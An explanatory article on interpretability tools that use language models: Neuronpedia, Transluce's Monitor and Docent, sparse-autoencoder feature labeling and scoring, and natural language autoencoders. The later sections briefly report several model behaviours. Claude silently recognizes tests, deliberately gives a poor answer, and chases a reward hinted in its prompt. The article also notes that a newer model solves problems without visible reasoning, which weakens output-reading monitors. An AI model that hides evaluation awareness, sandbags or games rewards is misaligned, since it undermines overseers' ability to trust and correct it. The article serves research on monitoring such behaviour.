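# Interpretability tools in which a human directs a language model

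## What the tools are and how the work is divided

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A large language model contains billions of numbers that no person wrote, so researchers need software to examine them, and much of that software now uses language models itself. In a human-steered tool, a person chooses the question and judges the answer, while a language model describes the studied model's internal parts, finds the relevant ones, sorts them and summarizes the results. Well-known examples are Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of open models, and two tools from the nonprofit lab Transluce. Monitor displays a model's internals, and Docent helps people read the records that AI agents produce.

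In one session with Monitor, a user asked Llama, Meta's downloadable language model, how many "rs" are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed the neurons that were most active on the question, each with a description that a language model had written beforehand, and grouped similar neurons into clusters. One cluster related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed those neurons, and Llama then correctly answered two.

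One success like this is weak evidence on its own. Without a control run in which the user suppresses an unrelated cluster, nobody can tell whether the rupee neurons caused the mistake or whether any disturbance would have corrected it. Researchers have also used the tool on better-known puzzles. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes using Monitor to work out why language models often rank 9.8 below 9.11.

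### Activations, features and labels

While a network processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model by current standards, has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

Neurons are hard to study individually because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each seem to represent one concept and usually involve many neurons. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to represent a list of activations using a few active features from a very large set.

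Let x be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entry fᵢ is the strength with which feature i fires, and for most features on most tokens it is zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions:

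x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant. Training pushes x̂ toward x and penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. Nothing in that objective rewards features that a person can understand. Many turn out to be understandable anyway, but someone has to check that case by case, and the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild has no features to inspect at all.

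A small example is Neuronpedia's *pythia-70m-deduped · 2-mlp-sm*, an SAE for one layer of a 70-million-parameter research model. Here x has 512 entries and the SAE has 32,768 features, or 64 per entry. If a row of W, with its offset, gives −0.4 on some token, ReLU changes that to zero and the feature is inactive. If it gives 3.1, the decoder adds 3.1 times that feature's direction to the sum.

After training, a feature has a number but no name. A label is a short description, usually written by a language model, of what the feature responds to or does. On Neuronpedia, for instance, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labeled feature 95404 of one Llama-3.1-8B SAE "references to the Old and New Testaments in the Bible". The feature's page draws on a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens.

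Labels for the same feature can disagree. For example, one feature on Neuronpedia is labeled both "phrases related to surveillance and monitoring" and "instances of the word 'monitoring'". The same page lists the ten next tokens that the feature promotes most strongly. Eight are forms of "monitor", and "surveillance" is ninth. This favors the narrower label but doesn't settle which is right, because labels like these describe the text that activates a feature, not the tokens it promotes. The feature activates on 0.020 percent of tokens, or one in 5,000, so a researcher who wants to check the labels has to look for relevant text.

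Steering is the more direct check, in which the researcher raises, lowers or switches off a feature during a run and watches how the output changes. In the notation above, strengthening feature i means replacing x with x + αdᵢ for a chosen α, and switching it off means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from x. The berry session used the equivalent method on neurons.

Some tools analyze the transcripts of AI agents without examining the model's internals. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, and its transcript is the full record of what it wrote, did and received. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is the length of a long novel. The tool's language model mainly reads these transcripts. A person writes a rubric that defines some behavior, and the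 model, acting as an "LLM judge", applies it to each transcript. Transluce gives "sycophancy" and "reading irrelevant files" as behaviors one might count this way, and lets experts label some transcripts to inform the judge.

### Six jobs, three arrangements

In an investigation with any of these tools, a person or a program has to do six jobs: choose the question, label the parts, retrieve the relevant ones, group them, judge the evidence, and test the conclusion by intervening. With transcripts, the parts are passages or whole runs, and intervening might mean repairing the agent's working environment and running the task again. In the berry session, the user chose the question, judged the clusters and decided what to suppress, while software did the rest.

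Other tools divide these jobs differently. In a fixed pipeline, designers set the steps in advance and nobody makes choices during the run. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline that generates labels for SAE features and then scores them. Automation helps because an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has laid out a staged procedure for transcripts, in which automated scanners turn free text into structured data that analysts can use for statistics.

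At the other end, an open-ended agent chooses its own next step, including which hypotheses to test. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) mentions an experiment of roughly this kind. Chanin had the model Claude try to improve SAEs autonomously and measure its results against a benchmark of 16,000 synthetic features for which the right answer is known.

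| Job | Fixed pipeline | Human-steered tool | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Designers, once, before the run | The researcher, again at every turn | A person sets the goal; the agent picks the hypotheses |
| Label | A language model, for every item | A language model, usually in advance; the researcher may correct it | A language model, often the agent itself |
| Retrieve | A script with the same filter throughout | Search software, on the researcher's query | The agent, with queries of its own |
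| Group | A set clustering step, if any | Software or a model proposes groups, or the researcher makes them by hand | The agent |
| Judge the evidence | A scoring model or formula | The researcher | The agent; a person may read its report |
| Test by intervention | The same test for every item, if any | The researcher picks the change; software carries it out | The agent designs and runs the test |

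The labeling row is nearly the same for all three arrangements because a language model writes most of the labels in each. Errors in those labels therefore affect everyone who uses them. The arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the question and who judges the evidence.

Tools rarely fit one category. Pipelines produce most of Neuronpedia's labels, which people then browse by hand. *NeuronScope* (2026) is somewhere between a pipeline and an agent, because it splits neuron labeling among several model agents. The first, a "Hypothesis Agent", drafts broad explanations from the passages on which a neuron fires most.

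Of these tools, Docent has shifted the most work from the user to the language model. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a system that helps users find problems in transcripts within minutes. Transluce later added *Docent Agent*, which lets a researcher type a single request, such as why GPT-5.1 Codex does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The agent then finds the tasks where scores fell, reads the failed runs and writes a report with citations.

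Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that none of this is visible in the finished report. Transluce therefore has the agent first write its analysis plan as an ordinary Python script, which, according to Transluce's documentation, people can read, edit and re-run. The steps in which a language model reads transcripts run only after a person has approved the plan.

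Transluce's sample requests for the Docent Agent include an instruction to accept the plan automatically, which skips the review that would otherwise come before the run. The agent works more or less alone during the run, though the user can still open the plan afterwards and trace each claim to the runs behind it.

### From a labeling game to a shared workbench

Neuronpedia began with nearly the opposite division of labor, in which people wrote the labels and language models graded them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and then built a role-playing game on top of it. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players produced more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Those scores came from a model, though, and a high score doesn't guarantee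 that a researcher would find the label useful.

The players' work was meant to train models to explain neurons accurately on their own, but the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, the researcher Joseph Bloom urged Lin to change direction, and Lin closed the game and turned the site into infrastructure for interpretability researchers, much of it for SAEs.

Neuronpedia's first grant was $2,500, in July 2023, according to *Regranting in 2026*, a review of past grants by the funder Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, Superalignment Fast Grants, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund donated later. Neuronpedia now also lists Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as supporters, and Anthropic's researchers developed several of the methods that the site displays.

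The company Goodfire released an interface for steering Llama-3-8B through SAE features in September 2024, and had retired it by February 2026, according to a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Transluce released Monitor in October 2024.

Transluce published Docent on March 24, 2025. On March 27 Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reported two new Anthropic papers on attribution graphs, which show which features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, builds its graphs from a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace parts of the original model. Transcoders are relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes. On March 31 Lin released Neuronpedia's source code and more than four terabytes of its data.

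Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 29, 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for producing attribution graphs, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship program. It computes how strongly each active feature affects the others and displays the result for a person to annotate. The person can then set features to any value and check whether the output changes as they would expect from their annotations.

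Neuronpedia added something new nearly every month or two in 2026. In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced pages for more than 64 million features across ten of Google's Gemma 3 models, and a demonstration that compares an ordinary Llama 70B with a copy whose activations are capped to stay close to its assistant persona (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April, the site added attribution graphs that include attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one token to another. In June, it added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the separate units of that mechanism, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

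The addition in May is the most relevant to how the work is divided. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that SAEs and attribution graphs produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". The new method translates an activation directly into text. Reliable translations would remove the need for separate steps for much of the labeling and some of the judging, but the method isn't reliable yet. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that the translations can be confabulated, meaning fluent but wrong. They also ask volunteers to "use the AI as a copilot, not the director".

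In July, Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents internally but does not write in its output. In an example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens lists "spiders" first. In August, Lin (2026) released the software that runs all of these tools and wrote in *Introducing: interp-engine* that he expects people to use it through their AI agents.

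### What Neuronpedia holds

In late November 2026 Neuronpedia listed 43 models, up from 11 at the time of its open-source release, and hosted more than five terabytes of data. Visitors can search over 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text through a model to see which ones activate. The site also has 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. The game's players produced only about 10,000 explanations, so contributors most likely generated the bulk of the 1.3 million with language models.

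The figure of 50 million is probably out of date or covers only part of the collection. Lin counted more than 60 million features and concepts in March 2025, before the Gemma 3 set was added.

All 43 models have downloadable weights, because reading activations requires access to the running network. Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models are therefore missing. Outside researchers can study those only from what the models write and do, for which they can use transcript tools such as Docent.

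## How a model turns internal activity into text

For most features, researchers see the label first and often see nothing else. A researcher who trusts a wrong label will overlook an important feature or base an argument on an irrelevant one, so it helps to know how a language model writes labels.

### Writing a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a full procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their program first ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded where each feature fired. The choice of text matters because a feature that never fires can't be labeled. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features never fired on this sample, compared with 1 percent on the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

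For each remaining feature, the program picked 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature fired, highlighted the tokens where it fired, and listed the strengths after each passage. A second language model, the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), read the passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common, which the program stored with the feature's number. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return to" and "want to quickly circle back", and its description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The estimated cost was $200 per million features.

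The explainer is given only 32 tokens at a time, so it is unlikely to correctly label a feature that responds to something several paragraphs back. The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues tended to get specific labels that missed the weaker cases when they used only the passages on which a feature fired most strongly. Sampling evenly from every level of strength made some labels too broad to be informative.

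Some features are hard to describe from the text that activates them because their function is to affect what comes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. It helps to show the explainer the tokens that such features promote.

Neuronpedia's labeling method np_max-act-logits lists the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that came right after its strongest activation in each passage. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example where each list helped. An older method had described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's promoted tokens were all cities, so the new label is "cities". For another feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given the label "citation numbers" under the older method. The token after the strongest activation was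 "8" every time, so the new label is "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help with that feature because they were unrelated to the number 8.

Because the explainer now focuses heavily on lists of single tokens and is instructed to be brief, Lin expects it to do worse on subtle patterns that run across longer texts, though he had not found an example when he announced the method.

### One feature, two labels

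Feature 89524, from a sparse autoencoder for layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has two labels on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the np_max-act method, wrote "the". At a user's request, OpenAI's o4-mini used an older method, oai_token-act-pair, and wrote that the feature responds to "key Christian doctrinal terms", especially references to the Bible, Scripture, God and Christ. Because both the model and the method differ, we can't tell which caused the disagreement.

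A user studying how Llama handles religion would take this feature for grammar and move on if they saw only the label "the". If they saw only the other label, they would count it as a religious feature and might strengthen it to try to make Llama talk about scripture.

The rest of the page does little to resolve this. The promoted tokens are fragments such as "raid", "anganese" and "neurotrans", and pieces of words in several other languages. The feature raises each by only 0.06. Showing the explainer this list probably would not have helped. In a 2026 copy of the page, the space for activating examples contains only the words "No Known Activations".

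The feature fires on 0.016 percent of tokens, or one in 6,250. The word "the" makes up very roughly one token in twenty of ordinary English, so a feature that fired on every "the" would fire about 300 times as often as this one. This feature could still fire on "the" in passages about Christianity, as in "the Lord" or "the Scriptures", in which case one explainer described the token and the other described the topic.

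A user can get good evidence of whether the feature responds to the word "the", to religious language, or only to the two together by running three sentences through the model and seeing where the feature fires. One sentence would use "the" in a sermon, another would use "the" in a bus timetable, and the third would contain religious words but no "the".

### Scoring a label

Pipelines use another language model, the scorer, to test whether a label predicts a feature's behavior, because nobody will test labels by hand for millions of features.

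In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the scorer reads the label and a passage and guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses pₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(pₜ − p̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

where p̄ and ā are the averages. Only the pattern counts. If the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 and the scorer guesses 0, 0, 10, 0, 5, then r is a perfect 1.

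Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers run it mostly on passages where the feature fires strongly. Paulo and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label should above all help someone tell passages where the feature fires from those where it doesn't. In their detection test, the scorer uses the label to predict whether the feature fires in each whole passage.

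Suppose feature 89524 really does fire on "the" in Christian texts. In this example, with invented numbers, the scorer gets 20 passages of 32 tokens each, 10 on which the feature fired and 10 chosen at random.

- With the label "the", the scorer says yes to all 10 firing passages, since each contains the word. But about 8 of the 10 random passages contain it too. The scorer is right on 100 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and the average is 0.60.
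- With the label about Christian terms, the scorer recognizes 9 of the 10 firing passages and correctly rejects all 10 random ones. The average is 0.95.

For yes-or-no answers, this average equals the AUC, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. The religious label has the highest score by a wide margin.

Fuzzing would reverse the result. In this test, the program marks tokens in each passage, sometimes the ones on which the feature fired and sometimes others, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right. The label "the" would score very well because the correct marks are all on "the", while the religious label would lead the scorer to expect them on "Lord" and "Scripture". Paulo and colleagues suggest running both tests for this reason. A label that scores well on fuzzing but poorly on detection probably names the right token and leaves out the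 context.

Even a label with a detection score of 0.95 can be a poor predictor of where a feature fires in ordinary text, because half of the test passages contain the feature and almost no ordinary passages do. Feature 89524 fires on one token in 6,250, so at most about 50 of every 10,000 ordinary passages would contain it. A scorer that uses the label to find 90 percent of those, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, would still score about 0.95. But it would pick out 45 passages that contain the feature and roughly 100 that don't.

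The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time from each of two models, then changed one thing about the scoring pipeline and scored the same features again. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score, while near 0 a researcher can learn almost nothing from the scores about which features have better labels. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

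| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The top row is the worrying one because a new random draw from the same text should change very little, yet it changed the ranking of features so much that the ten best by simulation or detection had no reliable overlap with the previous ten. This instability isn't visible in the averages. On Pythia, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Some of the instability in the second row may reflect real differences, since a feature can behave differently on computer code than on web pages.

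The samples had only 320,000 tokens per collection, so a feature as rare as 89524 would fire only about 50 times in each sample. Larger samples would probably make the scores somewhat more stable. Until someone shows that they do, a score of 0.8 for one label and 0.7 for another is weak evidence that the first label is better.

A good score on any of these tests is also little evidence of what will happen when a researcher steers with the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score. The scorer reads text that the model wrote normally and text it wrote with the feature strengthened, and the score is how much more likely the label seems after the strengthened text than after the normal text. A strong enough intervention will make any model repeat itself in an easily described way, so they compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts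 the model's next-token probabilities.

### Why a label can be bad

A researcher can't tell from a low score what to fix. Sometimes the feature has no coherent meaning, so no wording will help. It may just have been useful for reconstructing activations.

In other cases the concept is clear but the SAE has divided it arbitrarily. For example, one feature might fire on the name of every day except Friday, and another only on "Friday". An explainer given only passages where the first feature fires will label it "days of the week", and the scorer will then wrongly predict that it fires on "Friday". The accurate label, "days of the week except Friday", is hard to infer without passages where the feature doesn't fire. Such divisions are partly accidents of training, since SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. A user who suspects such a division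 can look through the similar features that Neuronpedia lists on each page.

Sometimes the explainer misses a real pattern, as with "say 8". This is the easiest case to fix, because a different prompt or a better model can produce a good label for the same feature. If several explainers and a person reading the examples all fail to find a pattern, the problem is more likely to be the feature than the explainer.

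Nobody has good figures for how common each cause is. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If that holds up, meaningless units are rarer in newer models than most researchers had thought, and the explainers are responsible for more of the failures. But the audit was preliminary, and its findings about neurons may not apply to SAE features. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the audit a solid contribution but objects to comparing the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, because the two measure different things.

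### Translating an activation into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for each activation, without needing a dictionary of features whose labels stay the same across prompts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three Claude models and released others for open models.

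An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and tries to recover h. Training minimizes the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: in the open-model versions it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind from which the reconstructor came closest.

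The objective doesn't require z to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore start by training both halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They asked Claude to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about" rather than just summarize it, so the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another's internal activity. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

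The researchers report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation is still missing from the text.

### Do the descriptions match anything?

The most direct test of a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the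 time.

An edit that repeatedly mentions mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude was planning. A second experiment avoids that problem. Claude was supposed to give an odd number, but it learned from the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, although neither word appears in the answers. This is better evidence that the text captured something Claude was using, but the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter the behavior, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Claude's public interface.

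In ordinary use, the descriptions have been most helpful for suggesting guesses to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

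They also looked for cases in which Claude recognizes a test without saying so in its output. A grader read the NLA's text for 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of that text mentioned being evaluated. The grader flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the grader flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. On a blackmail scenario, the method caught fewer cases than reading Claude's own writing did, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

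### Fluent and false

NLAs make things up at a substantial rate. When one NLA was given a passage on Korean historical records, its output included the false claim that the passage mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more often right than claims about names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens are more often right than one-off claims. They therefore read the output for its themes and repeated claims.

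The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, which the researchers see as a sign that the reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage invention. But when they deleted claims one at a time, removing a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false and unrelated one. For example, a claim that names the wrong chronicle still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history, so training does little to remove such claims.

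These rules of thumb concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by rereading it. People build NLAs to get claims about what the model believes or intends, but there is no text to check those claims against. Whether the same rules apply to them is an open question.

Critics doubt that reconstruction is the right test. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this result as early evidence that descriptions can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev also saw it mainly as a sign that the training loop works. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, which a topic and a final word can easily supply. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations,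 were better than Chalnev's decoder at classifying the same activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title. It notes that the reconstructor reads a description inside a fixed prompt, which puts it in a different state from the one the original text produced. A learned conversion then turns the reconstructor's state into an estimate of the original one.

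*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what this means for users. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on the small open model Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble real audits. In one, Qwen had to judge when an author wrote a book, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. It nearly always did better from NLA descriptions of four to eight random activations than from the document itself, so the descriptions bring out knowledge that Qwen has but doesn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so for these questions a researcher could just give the text to a stronger model.

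A harder task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the attempted changes to the method helped. The paper cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. This is a serious limitation, because what investigators most want to know is often whether the model would have done the same thing anyway.

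Longer training made some results worse. Scores on dating books and on surfacing the steps behind math answers rose early and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Training for reconstruction therefore helped users on these tasks only at first.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded verifiably true statements and penalized false ones. They used it only for the last 50 rounds. When they used it throughout, the descriptions became vague and noncommittal, which made them less likely to be false.

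NLAs might also do some of the labeling. Lin and Chanin fed the directions of SAE features to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they say they have no idea why this works. They also tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn existing labels into vectors, but these vectors almost always matched the features' directions poorly.

### Answering questions about an activation

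An NLA describes whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. Other tools take a question along with the activation. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues collect activations from conversations in which an instruction fixes some fact in advance, such as that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. They then train a model to answer questions about that fact. In symbols, training minimizes

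−log p(answer | question, activation)

averaged over the examples. Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles, and found that practice at reconstructing the surrounding text beforehand makes them better at answering.

This training works only on questions whose answers researchers already know. To answer an unfamiliar question, such as whether a model is hiding something, the oracle has to generalize from much more ordinary examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could move scores by 10 percent in either direction. When asked about a case in which Claude had deliberately given a poor answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated description of how users choose memorable brand names.

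The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents a user as Russian can answer yes because that sounds plausible, without using much information from the activation. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked about it gives stronger evidence, but the researcher has to read through a lot of irrelevant text to find it.

Huang and colleagues at Transluce developed predictive concept decoders to keep answers tied to the activation. An encoder first reduces the activation to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers the question from that list alone. The two are trained together to predict what the studied model does. A person can inspect the list behind an answer, which isn't possible with an ordinary oracle. But the concepts are learned directions, like SAE features, so they also need labels, which have the same problems as SAE feature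 labels.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The company's interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic uses them anyway, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read only the output. Lindsey also explained that the team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and toward safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months.

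## Searching for features by meaning, by example and by cluster

To use labels, a researcher first has to find the few that matter. One public set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. Researchers therefore search the labels for a description of what they want, or run a text through the model and see which features fire. Each method misses features that the other would find.

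### Searching the labels

A typed search looks for labels with a similar meaning to the query, even if they share no words with it. It relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the query's list q with each label's list l by cosine similarity:

cos(q, l) = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and typically much lower when the texts are unrelated. A search for "scripture" can therefore find a feature labeled "references to the Old and New Testaments in the Bible".

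This search uses only the features' labels, so a wrong label can keep a feature out of the results. For example, a search for Christian doctrine would miss feature 89524 if its only label were "the".

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) gives some idea of how much users lose by relying on labels. It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, and texts that a language model wrote with and without each concept. It compares two ways to detect each concept, using either the feature that carries the label or the feature that best separates a set of example texts, whatever its label. On new texts, the labeled feature had an average AUC of 0.695 and the feature picked from examples had 0.917.

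The search query was the label itself, so a real user's typed search would probably do no better. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts, so many of them were evidently recognizable from vocabulary alone. The features picked from examples may also have been responding to particular words.

The examples gave no such advantage for steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the labeled features scored 0.165 and those picked from examples 0.157. One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that features that respond clearly to some input rarely have a clear effect on the output. One of their features, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a feature in layer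 22 that promotes the word "hair" worked much better and produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature an output score. They strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the model becomes to write the tokens that the feature should promote. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

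The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* reported for those layers. Their own scores were higher than these even before filtering, so some of the gain must come from other differences in the setup. The filtered average covers only the features that passed, and a user who wants to steer toward a particular concept may find that no feature for it passes.

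Researchers can also find features using text that people have tagged by topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, with tags such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature fired in each post, and matched features to the tags they predicted best. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels did much worse.

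Better labels explain only part of that gap. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the selection itself helped. They kept only the 50 best matches from each run. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a researcher who needs a specific concept can't choose from the 50 best matches regardless of topic.

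### Running a text through the model

The other kind of search starts from an example, such as the sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* in Neuronpedia's guide. The model processes the sentence, and the site ranks features by how strongly they fire on any of its tokens. When the user selects only the tokens of the book's title and searches again, the first result is a feature that fires on the adjective "Great", which doesn't help a user looking for a feature about Victorian novels.

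Mislabeled features still appear in these results because the ranking ignores labels. The main nuisance is features that fire on almost everything. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a version of the search that shows the top features for each token and lets users hide features that fire too often. Users can also hide the marker at the start of the text, where activations can be high enough to obscure everything else.

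Hiding common features can remove the one that the user wants. Lin wanted a feature for words that start with "z", and had to loosen the filter on common features because such a feature fires more often than one for "zebra". He found a candidate that activated on all 427 words he tested from a Scrabble list of words starting with "z". This test doesn't show whether the feature stays inactive on other words.

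A feature that doesn't fire on the chosen text won't appear. A random text of 50 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance of activating a feature as rare as feature 89524. Users can improve the odds by choosing a text on the right topic, but only if they already know the topic. For instance, if a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase, a researcher could run hundreds of ordinary texts without activating the responsible feature.

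### How Monitor narrows the search

Transluce's Monitor uses both kinds of search and adds clustering. It starts from something the model did, such as a wrong answer, so the user doesn't need to guess the relevant concept. It searches a database of labels for the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

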